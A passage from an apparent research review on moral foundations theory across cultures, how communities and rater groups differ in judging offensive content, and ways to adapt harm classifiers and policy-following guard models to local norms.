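Each nation had only about 205 participants, so each national result is uncertain, but the overall pattern is a reason not to treat "individualizing" and "binding" as universal categories. The pattern also matters for scorers that use one foundation as evidence about another, as a prompted model may do when it scores all five at once. If texts follow the same pattern as questionnaires, a scorer that has learned from American posts to separate care from authority could misjudge texts from places where people usually invoke the two together.

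#### Later tests

The Ghanaian analysis used answers from 1,049 trainee teachers. The six foundations fitted the data well, with a CFI of 0.980, but the evidence for the two broader groups, individualizing and binding, was weak because these factors correlated at 0.97 and were almost impossible to tell apart. The purity items were also not very consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.58 against a usual minimum of 0.70. The researchers found strict invariance between men and women, but this does not show whether Ghanaian scores are comparable with scores from elsewhere.

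In Türkiye, a model with six foundations fitted the answers of 1,099 adults with a CFI of 0.990. Here too, one general moral factor described the broader pattern better than two groups of foundations did. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* also mentions British and American data in which loyalty split into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation. This fits the items, since the three with the highest loadings on loyalty are all about one's country. Someone who would never betray a friend but dislikes patriotism could score low on loyalty.

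Whether the scales count as reliable depends partly on the statistic used. Atari and colleagues reported an omega of 0.83 for purity in Belgium. *The immorality of too much money*, which used the MFQ-2 in 20 nations, reports 0.68 for purity there using Cronbach's alpha, the more traditional statistic. The lower figure makes the Belgian scale look less clearly reliable, but it doesn't mean the scale is unsound, because alpha often underestimates reliability.

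*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a published plan to test a German version of the questionnaire on about 1,200 people.

#### How much invariance is enough?

Researchers disagree about how much measurement invariance to require. Some insist on scalar invariance before comparing averages and strict invariance before comparing raw scores. Others think that matching structure or loadings is enough for most psychological questions, and that rigid standards would discard meaningful findings. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research.

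Whether the foundations are similar enough across cultures depends on how the scores will be used. A researcher testing whether people high in purity are also more religious within each of several countries doesn't need equal intercepts. But they are necessary for someone who plans to set a stricter moderation threshold in one country because its average purity score is half a point higher, since a difference in intercepts alone could produce that gap.

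### Morality as cooperation

The main rival to MFT starts from a different question. Oliver Scott Curry and others argue that morality consists of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation, such as how to share resources or avoid costly fights. On this view, anything that counts as moral should solve one of these problems. The theory identifies seven kinds of cooperation:

| Kind | What people value | Closest concern in MFT |
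|---|---|---|
| Family | Looking after relatives | Part of care |
| Group | Loyalty and adopting local customs | Loyalty |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours, not free-riding | Fairness |
| Heroism | Courage in a conflict | None |
| Deference | Giving way to superiors | Authority |
| Fairness | Dividing disputed resources fairly | Fairness, especially equality |
| Property | Respecting what others own | None |

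The theory has no separate category for care or purity. Its supporters argue that family and group values already include care, and that purity isn't directly about cooperation. The lack of a purity category is a serious gap for detecting hate speech, where purity language is common. But MFT has no obvious category for accusations of cowardice, such as "Their men hid while the women fought", or accusations about property, such as "They take over any house you leave empty". A scorer built on MFT might label the first as betrayal and the second as cheating, or miss both.

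The Turkish participants answered questionnaires for both theories and played two money-sharing games, with real payouts for a few of them. The MFQ-2 explained an average of 12% of the differences in such things as religiosity and political views, compared with 5% for the cooperation questionnaire. The cooperation questionnaire predicted behaviour better. Its total score correlated at 0.22 with how much people paid into a shared pot, compared with 0.06 for the MFQ-2. Both correlations are small, and the two questionnaires weren't fully comparable because the cooperation questionnaire included only questions about the relevance of each concern.

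A detector can use both theories, as CHARM already does. Researchers could test directly whether cooperation scores would help detect insults about cowardice or theft.

### Moral words in other languages

Even a perfect questionnaire wouldn't show that words express the same moral concerns everywhere. People in two countries might care equally about purity but use different words for it, or use the same word for different concerns. There are three main ways to make a word list in another language, and each relies on different assumptions.

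Translating an English list takes the least work and keeps the same categories. The usual check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the list back into English and somebody compares it with the original. This catches mistranslations but not concepts that the English list lacks. No English entry translates to *qeirat*, so a translated Persian list would omit it and still pass the check.

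Some concepts are difficult to translate even in full sentences. Atari and colleagues mention trouble with an MFQ item about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural". A list of single words gives a translator even less context. For example, the Portuguese word for "clean" looks like a purity word, but in Brazilian politics it often refers to the Clean Record law, which bars convicted politicians from office and has more to do with cheating than purity.

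Local experts can instead write the list from scratch. They would think of *qeirat*, but would then have to decide which category to put it in. A new category would add a feature that was absent when the decision rule was trained on English scores. Putting it under loyalty would keep the old features but change what the loyalty score means.

A third method is to ask many native speakers to mark moral passages in real texts. The eMFD was built this way from American news. The resulting weights reflect actual usage, but only in the kind of text marked. A list built from newspapers could miss the slang that matters most in comments.

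The Japanese and Chinese versions of the MFD have more entries than the English original, but many of the English entries are stems that can each match several words, so a longer list doesn't necessarily cover more concerns or work better.

#### Evidence from tweets

Trager and colleagues grouped the moral categories in each of four languages (English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese) by how similar their words were. The two poles of a foundation, such as loyalty and betrayal, tended to share vocabulary. This suggests that a word list may find the right foundation more easily than the right pole.

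Other patterns differed by language. In Persian, the virtues of different foundations had similar vocabulary, so a word list might not distinguish them well. In Italian and Portuguese, the vices were more spread out. Non-moral tweets varied most, resembling virtue language in some cases and vice language in others. Where harmless tweets share words with vices, a detector based on vice words would raise more false alarms.

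The categories were also unevenly distributed. Tweets labelled "authority" contained about 15% of the words in the Persian collection and 1% in the Italian one. Tweets labelled "loyalty" contained 18% in Portuguese and 2% in Italian. The annotators' habits may explain some of this, along with culture and topic. No words in the Persian collection came from tweets labelled non-moral, compared with about 15% in Italian. The single Persian annotator may have been more inclined to see moral content.

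A better test would be to give the same texts, carefully translated, to several annotators in each language. This would remove differences in topic, so researchers could see whether annotators and scorers still disagreed about the foundations.

### What each failure would do to a classifier

If the questionnaire fails, this affects anyone who sets weights or thresholds using national averages. It also affects scorers that compare texts with questionnaire statements, as in the computational study of samurai ethics. In that design, a statement that means different things in different places becomes part of the scorer, so the item about the body as a temple would be a risky choice. A detector that learned only from labelled texts is unaffected.

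If words signal different concerns, the detector itself gives wrong answers. The equation for questionnaire items helps to show how. Let $c_f$ be how strongly local readers see foundation $f$ in a text, and suppose the scorer's output is $m_f=\tau_f+\lambda_f c_f$. In the community where the detector was trained, let $\tau_f=0$ and $\lambda_f=1$. Elsewhere, the weighted sum behind the detector's probability becomes:

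$$b+\sum_f w_f m_f=\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\tau_f\Big)+\sum_f (w_f\lambda_f)\,c_f$$

A change in the intercepts $\tau_f$ works like a change in the constant $b$. Suppose everyday religious phrases add 0.2 to every purity score in the new community, and the weight on purity is 4. The log-odds of every text then rise by 0.8, so a harmless text whose probability should be 0.40 gets 0.60, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. The ranking of texts stays the same, so AUC doesn't change, and moving the threshold corrects the error.

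A change in the loadings $\lambda_f$ does more damage. If the scorer detects care as well as before but picks up only a quarter of the local purity language, purity has a quarter of its proper influence. This changes the order in which texts are ranked, which no threshold can correct. Refitting the weights would help if the purity scores were merely too small, but a larger weight can't recover insults that the scorer misses entirely. Detecting those requires new words or new training texts.

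Developers could find out which problem they have by asking several local readers to rate a few hundred texts for each foundation, then plotting the scorer's output against the average rating. A line with the same slope as in the original community but a different height suggests that the intercepts differ, while a flatter line suggests that the loadings do. If the purity score follows the readers' ratings for loyalty more closely than their ratings for purity, the scorer is measuring the wrong concern.

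## How communities differ over what is harmful

A harm detector built on a perfectly accurate moral scorer could still fail, because communities disagree about how bad a text must be to count as harmful. The largest study of this problem found clear differences between regions of the world, but far larger differences between people from the same country. A detector tuned to a country's average judgment will therefore still give results that many people there disagree with.

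### Rating the same comments in 21 countries

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Three of the four researchers worked at Google. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presented the participants' ratings as a dataset and analysed them further.

The study used 4,554 English comments from two Jigsaw collections. Half were comments on which Jigsaw's annotators had tended to disagree. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% contained moral language, according to a classifier trained on the MFTC. Each person rated 35 of these comments, plus five plainly harmless ones as an attention check, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region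 rated each comment. Everyone then completed the MFQ-2, which scores each foundation from 1 to 5.

Average offensiveness ratings were highest in the Arab Culture region (Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), at 1.19, and in Latin America, at 1.13, where 0 means not offensive at all. They were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), both at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The three exceptions were North America with Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian Cultural Sphere, and Oceania with the Sinosphere. The regional differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status.

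To test whether regions differed because people had different ideas of what "offensive" means, the researchers gave half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and "fighting or hurtful words" meant to insult a person or group. The F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the variation expected by chance, was 15.22 among people who saw the definition and 18.95 among those who didn't. A shared definition therefore seems to narrow the differences somewhat, but they remained significant.

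With about 150,000 ratings, even small differences can be statistically significant. The gap between the highest and lowest regions is 0.39 points, while the standard deviation of the ratings within those regions is between 1.2 and 1.5.

### Differences between individuals

The same statistical model shows how much of the variation in ratings lies at each level:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
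| Individuals within a country | 39.5% |
| Countries within a region | 2.9% |
| Regions | 0.7% |
| The comments themselves, and everything else | 56.9% |

Differences between individuals account for about eleven times as much variation as countries and regions combined. The typical gap between two people's average ratings grows with the square root of the variance between them. Compared with two people from the same country, two people from different regions therefore differ by a factor of:

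$$\sqrt{\frac{39.5+2.9+0.7}{39.5}}\approx1.04$$

That is only about 4% more.

This limits what a detector can gain from regional tuning. Suppose a worldwide system predicts that everyone's average rating of the comments will be 1.0, and a regional version predicts 1.19 for people in the Arab Culture region. If the overall standard deviation of ratings is about 1.3, the 39.5% share implies that individuals' averages spread around 1.19 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Assuming a bell-shaped spread, the regional prediction would be closer than the worldwide one for about 55% of people there. The benefit would usually be smaller in regions nearer the worldwide average.

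Some of the individual variation may come from how people use rating scales, since some people avoid the extremes regardless of what they think of a comment. Individual variation also includes differences between smaller communities within a country, such as religious groups or the members of an online forum.

The variance split also concerns only how severe people are on average. Two regions could have the same average but object to different comments, and that difference would fall into the last row of the table. *D3CODE* examines this by comparing how well people agree with others in their own region and with people elsewhere. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

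| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

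In the first six regions, people agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders. But agreement was very low everywhere, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen divisive comments. A detector trained on one region's majority votes would learn a standard that many people in the region don't share.

Some comments split the regions evenly. One blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes in sport. A majority of raters called it offensive in the Arab Culture region, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions. But with as few as three raters per region, a majority could be just two people, so results for single comments are unreliable.

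### Care and purity

Davani and colleagues then tested whether moral values explain the regional differences. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of one variable on another into a direct part and a part that passes through a third variable:

$$c=c'+ab$$

Here $c$ is the difference in ratings between two regions, $a$ is the difference in their average care scores, and $b$ is how much ratings rise with each point of care. The product $ab$ is the part of the difference in ratings that care accounts for, and $c'$ is the rest. For example, if one region scored 0.5 higher on care and each point added 0.14 to ratings, care would account for 0.07 points of the difference.

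Of the six foundations, only care and purity were significant mediators, with estimated effects of −0.034 and −0.007. The minus signs depend on how the analysis codes the regions. The paper gives one figure per foundation for all eight regions together, so it isn't clear which regions the figures compare. If the figures are in rating points, both are small compared with the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest regions.

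Mediation analysis also can't establish causes from a single survey. People who tend to choose high numbers could score high on care and also rate more comments as very offensive. That habit should affect all six foundations, though, and only two showed the effect. The purity result is further weakened by differences in how nations answer the MFQ-2, which make their average purity scores hard to compare.

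The relationship also varied by region. The association between higher care and purity scores and higher offensiveness ratings was strongest in the Arab Culture region, while in the Sinosphere higher scores were associated with lower ratings.

#### A person's values and the national average

The researchers also split each person's care score into the average for that person's country and the person's departure from it:

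$$\text{Care}_i=\text{Care}_{\text{country}}+(\text{Care}_i-\text{Care}_{\text{country}})$$

For each point a person scored above the national average, ratings were 0.14 points higher, a highly significant result. The national average itself was not a significant predictor ($p$ = 0.087). For purity, a person's difference from the average had a smaller but significant effect of 0.05 per point, and the national average again had no significant effect.

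In a country with an average care score of 4.0, a person who scores 4.5 would give comments ratings about 0.21 points higher than a person who scores 3.0. The national average would not by itself reliably predict how either person's ratings compare with those from other countries.

National averages may still matter. The estimate for the national average on care was larger than the individual one, at 0.27 per point, but it depends on only 21 countries. Working back from the $p$ value gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.58, which includes both no effect and an effect much larger than the individual one.

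The effect of a person's care score on their ratings is well established but small. A one-point difference in care score changes ratings by 0.14, while people's average ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8. Most of the variation in how easily people are offended must therefore come from something other than their care scores.

People with similar moral profiles didn't form especially consistent groups. Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six clusters by their MFQ-2 scores. Members of only one cluster agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders, compared with six of the eight groups when raters were sorted by region. Members of another cluster, who had the lowest scores on most foundations, agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

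### Raters' values and the moral content of texts

The MFQ-2 measures a rater's moral values, while a moral scorer measures the moral content of a text. A rater who cares a lot about purity might be offended by a crude insult to someone's intelligence, even though the insult has nothing to do with purity. The mediation results concern only raters' values, so they don't show that a text's care or purity score would help a detector in any region.

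*D3CODE* supports Vargas and colleagues' claim that annotators' moral values help explain why they disagree about offensive language. Vargas and colleagues also cite it as evidence that moral categories improve "cross-lingual robustness and transfer". It can't support that claim, because it uses only English comments and doesn't test a classifier trained in one language on another.

One result in *D3CODE* does concern the moral content of texts. Davani and colleagues measured how much the regions' majority votes differed on each comment, using the standard deviation of the votes:

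| Type of comment | Disagreement between regions |
|---|---|
| Mentions a social group | 0.47 |
| Randomly selected from divisive comments | 0.41 |
| Contains moral language | 0.31 |

Regions disagreed least about comments with moral language, which mildly supports the transfer claim. But the researchers chose the comments in the second row because they were divisive, so the comparison favours the moral comments in the third row. Regions may also have agreed that most of the moral comments were harmless, which would be weak evidence about hateful comments that use moral language.

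The dataset could support a better test. Researchers could score all 4,554 comments with a moral scorer and fit a separate equation for each region $r$:

$$\text{average rating}_r(x)=b_r+\sum_f w_{f,r}\,m_f(x)$$

A detector would need only local thresholds if the constants $b_r$ were all that differed between regions. It would also need local weights if the weights $w_{f,r}$ differed, for example because degrading language counted heavily in one region and hardly at all in another. The test would still be limited to English.

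### How Perspective API compares with regional ratings

Differences between raters matter because a toxicity classifier will match some people's judgements better than others'. Davani and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with each region's majority votes. The correlation was highest for Latin America and the Arab Culture region, and lowest for Oceania and the Sinosphere. They were particularly concerned about the low correlation with North American votes, since they assume North American websites are the main users of the API's English version.

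One explanation they offer is that companies recruit many of the crowdworkers who label such data from the Global South. Another is that Perspective tends to give high scores, whereas people in Oceania and the Sinosphere rarely give high ratings. A difference in averages alone wouldn't lower a correlation, but if people in a region call very few comments offensive, their ratings have little variation for a classifier to match. Many of the comments were also borderline, so correlations on ordinary comments would probably be higher everywhere.

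Agreement with Perspective was also higher among people who scored high on care, rising by 0.027 for each extra point. This could mean that Perspective has learned a standard close to theirs. Severity alone could also explain it, because people with high care scores rate comments as more offensive and Perspective's scores are high too.

### Who took part

The samples don't represent whole countries. The raters all came from an online survey panel and had to report reading and writing English well, which excludes far more people in Egypt or Vietnam than in Australia. About 74% of the Ghanaian raters were 30 or younger, while 49% of the Japanese ones were over 50. Only 43 people took part in South Korea and 57 in Qatar.

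Some participants who reported being fluent may still have been unable to judge slang and sarcasm. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania answered "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% in the other regions. It seems unlikely that they understood less, since these regions include the main English-speaking countries. Participants elsewhere may have been more willing to guess, in which case some of their ratings reflect misunderstandings.

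The Chinese sample stands out most, with an average rating below 0.6 from 176 raters. About two thirds of these raters were between 30 and 50, an unusually high share. The researchers suggest that the low ratings could reflect either Chinese norms or this particular group of raters. When China was excluded, the main regional differences remained, and care and purity were still significant mediators, with somewhat larger effects.

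Other conclusions depend heavily on whether China is included. Across all 21 countries, cultural similarity to the United States had no significant relationship with ratings ($p$ = 0.18). Without China, people in more similar countries found the comments significantly less offensive ($p$ = 0.005). China's sample was small and unusual, so a finding that depends on it is a poor basis for a moderation policy. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues also warn that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive doesn't by itself justify a different policy for that group.

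### Norms in online forums

People in the same country can belong to forums with very different rules. For *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) collected about 20,000 comments that moderators had removed from 3,234 Reddit forums, and about 32,000 that had stayed up in the same discussions. They included only removals for which a moderator had cited a specific rule.

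Perspective missed 42% of the removed comments. Most of those comments may have been removed for reasons other than harm, because only 55% of all removals were for incivility or hate speech. The rest included harassment and trolling, but also violations that a toxicity classifier isn't meant to detect, such as spam, off-topic posts and incorrect formatting.

Park and colleagues also trained classifiers for each type of violation, with and without the forum's name in front of the comment. Adding the name raised F1 for incivility by eight points, which suggests that the same words can be acceptable in one forum and not in another.

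The error analysis suggests that at least part of the improvement came from the forum's name helping the classifier predict which rule a moderator would cite. In the test for harassment, adding the name removed 154 false alarms, and in 106 of these cases moderators had removed the comment for incivility instead. For instance, a moderator of a forum for players of an old version of World of Warcraft removed a comment calling somebody a "stupid idiot" under the civility rule, because the forum had no rule on harassment. Moderators would have removed the comment whether or not their forum had a harassment rule.

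Reclaimed slurs are a clearer case of words that change meaning between communities. "Dinner with my favourite queers tonight" is affectionate when a gay man writes it to his friends, but may be an insult from a hostile stranger. A moral scorer could detect loyalty in the sentence, but couldn't identify the speaker from the text alone. The name of the forum where it was posted would provide a clue, but using it would also make the detector more likely to miss abuse from outsiders who come there to attack members.

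A community that reclaims slurs isn't necessarily more tolerant of abuse. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ people were stricter than others. If a classifier wrongly flags reclaimed words in an LGBTQ+ forum, raising its flagging threshold for all language would therefore be the wrong response.

### How different groups rate assistant replies

Several datasets address the same question for AI assistants. One, DICES-990, contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India judged whether the chatbot's last reply in each conversation was unsafe for any reason.

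*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses DICES to compare the standards of different groups. The researchers grouped annotators by gender, age, education or ethnicity, trained a separate model on each group's majority labels, and compared the rules the models learned. Because a model can also learn odd rules by chance, they checked whether the rules unique to one group applied mainly to replies on which the groups disagreed. They do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

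For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to 1,761 prompts related to gender. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. The reported difference is 18%, which probably means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, rather than scores that were 18% lower, because the statistical model works with odds.

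Political views, ethnicity and age had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, though answers to other questions did differ by politics and ethnicity. For example, conservatives rated the replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Agreement within each group was low here too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. The differences between groups could still influence how an assistant replies. When Ali and colleagues fine-tuned language models on women's toxicity ratings, the models produced slightly less toxic replies than those fine-tuned on men's. However, the chatbot that wrote the original replies had no safety filtering, so people might disagree in other ways about a current assistant's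 replies.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate 150 requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, imagining that an assistant had answered each one helpfully and accurately. They selected many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects academic studies of self-harm mention most often. More liberal, more educated and male participants gave lower ratings, while people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ones.

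The political result differs from the one for toxicity in chatbot replies, and Davani and colleagues cite earlier research that also found political differences in safety labels. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different. Someone may object to a sexist reply but see little harm in answering a risky question, so a developer can't assume that liberals or conservatives are stricter in general.

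Li and colleagues also gave their participants the 20-item MFQ, so their study is one of the few to combine moral foundations with judgements of an assistant's behaviour. But they merged the answers with measures of empathy, personality and other values into three broad factors, so the results can't show what care or purity contributes on its own.

Participants' traits, including those three factors, explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%. The requests ranged from harmless to extremely harmful by design, so their features explained more of the variation than they would in a narrower set.

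The 2% is compatible with the 39.5% that Davani and colleagues attributed to individuals, because the 2% covers only what demographic questions and psychological questionnaires could predict, while the 39.5% covers every consistent difference between people. Some of the remaining differences are also predictable, since language models given examples of a participant's own ratings predicted that person's other ratings better than models given only the group's averages.

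## Adapting a classifier to a community

A detector that works badly in a new community may not need rebuilding. Its developers have five main options, and the best one is usually the cheapest that repairs the actual fault:

| Option | What it takes | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A small set of local harm labels | A community that is stricter or more lenient overall |
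| Refit the decision rule's weights | A few hundred local harm labels | A community that cares more about some foundations and less about others |
| Retrain the scorer | Thousands of local texts with moral labels | Slang, jargon and local triggers that the scorer misreads |
| Predict individual raters | Many ratings, with a record of who gave each one | A majority vote that hides whose judgement counts |
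| Give a guard model the written rules | A policy, and a large model to apply it to every text | Norms that no fixed set of features describes |

The last option costs little to set up, since somebody only has to write the policy. It is the most expensive to run.

### Two communities with one scorer

Suppose a parish forum and a horror-film forum share a moral scorer that works equally well on both. The parish forum cares a great deal about purity, and its moderators' labels produced this decision rule:

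$$P(\text{harmful})=\sigma(-2+4D+4H)$$

$D$ is the score for degradation, the vice pole of purity, and $H$ is the score for harm. The detector flags a comment if the probability is above 0.5. The horror fans have no objection to gore, but they do object to threats. After refitting on their labels, the rule becomes $\sigma(-2+0.5D+5H)$. All the numbers here are invented:

| Comment | $D$ | $H$ | Harmful to the parish? | Harmful to the horror fans? | Parish rule | Refitted rule |
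|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gloriously filthy. More gore, please." | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | No | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| "Someone should break your legs." | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| "I'd happily eat my lunch in that morgue." | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes | No | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| "You need a good slap." | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| "The film starts at eight." | 0 | 0.1 | No | No | 0.17 | 0.18 |

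The parish rule classifies all five comments correctly for the parish. On the horror forum, it wrongly flags the two comments about gore. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes one of these false alarms but misses the threatened slap, and raising it to 0.90 misses both threats. Every threshold produces at least two errors, because the rule ranks praise for gore above a threat to break somebody's legs. Its AUC on the horror forum is 0.50, no better than guessing. The refitted rule ranks both threats above the other three comments and classifies all five correctly.

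Refitting can't help the classifier detect a threat in slang that the scorer doesn't recognise, because the threat would score 0 on both poles and get a probability of 0.12 under either rule.

A few hundred labels are enough to adjust a handful of weights, but a fresh fit on so little data can be erratic. A safer method starts from the old weights and penalises large departures from them:

$$\min_{b,w}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\sum_f\big(w_f-w_f^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

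Here $y_i$ is the local label for text $x_i$. A large $\lambda$ keeps the new weights close to the old ones, which have no effect when $\lambda=0$. Developers can try several values and keep the one whose classifier best predicts held-out local labels.

Harmful examples are harder to collect when harm is rare. If 2% of texts are harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. Developers can sample more heavily from texts that the old detector scored highly, provided that they weight the labels to correct for this when fitting. If they take one in five of the high-scoring texts and one in fifty of the rest, each label from the rest should count ten times as much as one from the high-scoring texts.

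### Evidence on thresholds, weights and scorers

Kumar and colleagues used their American survey, in which each participant rated 20 comments, to test how well Perspective thresholds predict which comments people would not want to see. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with a single threshold for everyone to 0.68 with a separate threshold for each person. Separate thresholds for demographic groups had a much smaller effect, ranging from a 2.7% loss in accuracy for race to a 20.6% gain for age.

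The gain from personal thresholds is probably much smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the common threshold to maximise F1, and at that threshold the detector flagged nearly every comment. Its precision and accuracy imply that people wanted to remove roughly a third of the comments, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. The researchers also appear to have chosen and tested each personal threshold on the same 20 ratings. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which flags every comment.

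For refitting and retraining, the best comparison comes from Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, a benchmark of 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums (subreddits). They trained each type of classifier twice, once on all the forums together and once separately for each forum. The AUC scores were:

| Classifier | One for all forums | One per forum, average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on fixed features | 0.65 | 0.69 |
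| Gradient boosting on fixed features | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Among the local adaptations, refitting the weights of logistic regression improved performance the most. But ModernBERT trained on all the forums beat logistic regression fitted to each one, so a better representation of the text helped more than local weights. Each local model had up to 4,000 training comments, far more than the few hundred that a small community could label.

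These results concern what communities like, and they may not hold for harm. The classifiers had to separate the top 5% of a forum's comments, ranked by votes, from the bottom 70%, and the fixed features included toxicity and sentiment but no moral foundations. Votes would make poor labels for harm, because when Goyal and colleagues ranked comments by low toxicity alone, the AUC was 0.45, so popular comments were, if anything, slightly more toxic.

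Retraining the scorer itself has less direct support. The Portuguese model that Vargas and colleagues fine-tuned on Brazilian comments scored moral content much better than CHARM did, but nobody has tested how much such an improvement helps a harm detector. Small communities also lack the labelled comments needed for retraining. To address this, *MoMoE* (2025) proposes building expert models from 10,000 comments in each of seven large subreddits and combining them.

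### Choosing whose judgements count

All of these methods normally learn from majority votes. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict how each rater would score a comment, from 0 for not toxic to 4 for extremely toxic. Whoever runs the detector then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted scores in each, and takes the median of those averages. The comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1, "slightly toxic".

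On comments not used in training, jury learning, which predicts each rater's score individually, missed the actual score by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the crowd's score. A version given only each rater's demographic groups missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

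The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the juries as among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters. The study shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, since there is no neutral standard to judge them by.

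Building a jury requires a dataset that identifies its raters, but most datasets report only the combined label. The 21-country ratings collected by Davani and colleagues include each rater's moral foundation scores, so a developer could choose jurors by how much they care about purity. The gain might be small, because people with similar moral profiles in that study didn't agree especially well.

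### Guard models that follow a written policy

Some guard models take a policy and a text as input and classify whether the text breaks the policy. Users can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models that work this way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends them when rules change quickly, when labels are scarce, or when explaining a decision matters more than making it quickly.

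OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model an F1 of 82.9% on its 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. On a harder internal test that applied several policies at once, the model got every policy right for only 46.3% of texts. Its accuracy on each policy could be much higher, at about 86% with five policies and independent errors. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the model working from the policy alone.

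Identifying violations of a community's own rules is a harder test. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses 13,371 comments that moderators in 1,989 subreddits had publicly identified as breaking a rule. It pairs each with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to. Models received the subreddit's rules and had to choose the one the comment broke or answer "No rules broken". Always answering "No rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting scored 55.0% from the comment alone and at most 57.7% with the surrounding discussion.

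Accuracy varied widely between rules. It was 69% for civility rules and 63% for self-promotion, but 43% for rules against low-effort comments and 44% for relevance. Civility is much closer to harm detection than the other rules are, so guard models may be more useful for this purpose than the benchmark's overall figure suggests.

False alarms are a more serious problem. Without context, GPT-5.2 cleared only 69.2% of the acceptable comments. If 2% of a forum's comments broke a rule, that error rate would produce about 300 false alarms in every 1,000 comments. The rate should be lower for ordinary comments than for those from a discussion in which somebody broke a rule, but it would have to be far lower before a moderator could let such a model remove comments unsupervised.

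#### Adding past decisions

Moderators interpret written rules in the light of earlier cases, and a model can do something similar. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that accept ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of written text. They gave each model the full rules, with or without the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. The figures show how often Jev chose exactly the right answer:

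| Test | Rules only | Rules and five past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| *PluRule* test set, all subreddits | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Facebook's 41 hate speech policies | 29.4% | 51.6% |

In the six subreddits, Jev identified the broken rule in 62.3% of violations when given past decisions and 37.1% without them. It cleared about 68% of acceptable comments either way, so the past decisions did not reduce false alarms. Laya gained much less and did slightly worse in the six subreddits, so the method's benefit depends on the model.

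Five past decisions take far less work to collect than a new training set, and their similarity to the new case may matter. When Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-4o three examples from the same forum without matching them to the comment, AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. That task differs from the one that used five past decisions, however, so the results aren't directly comparable.

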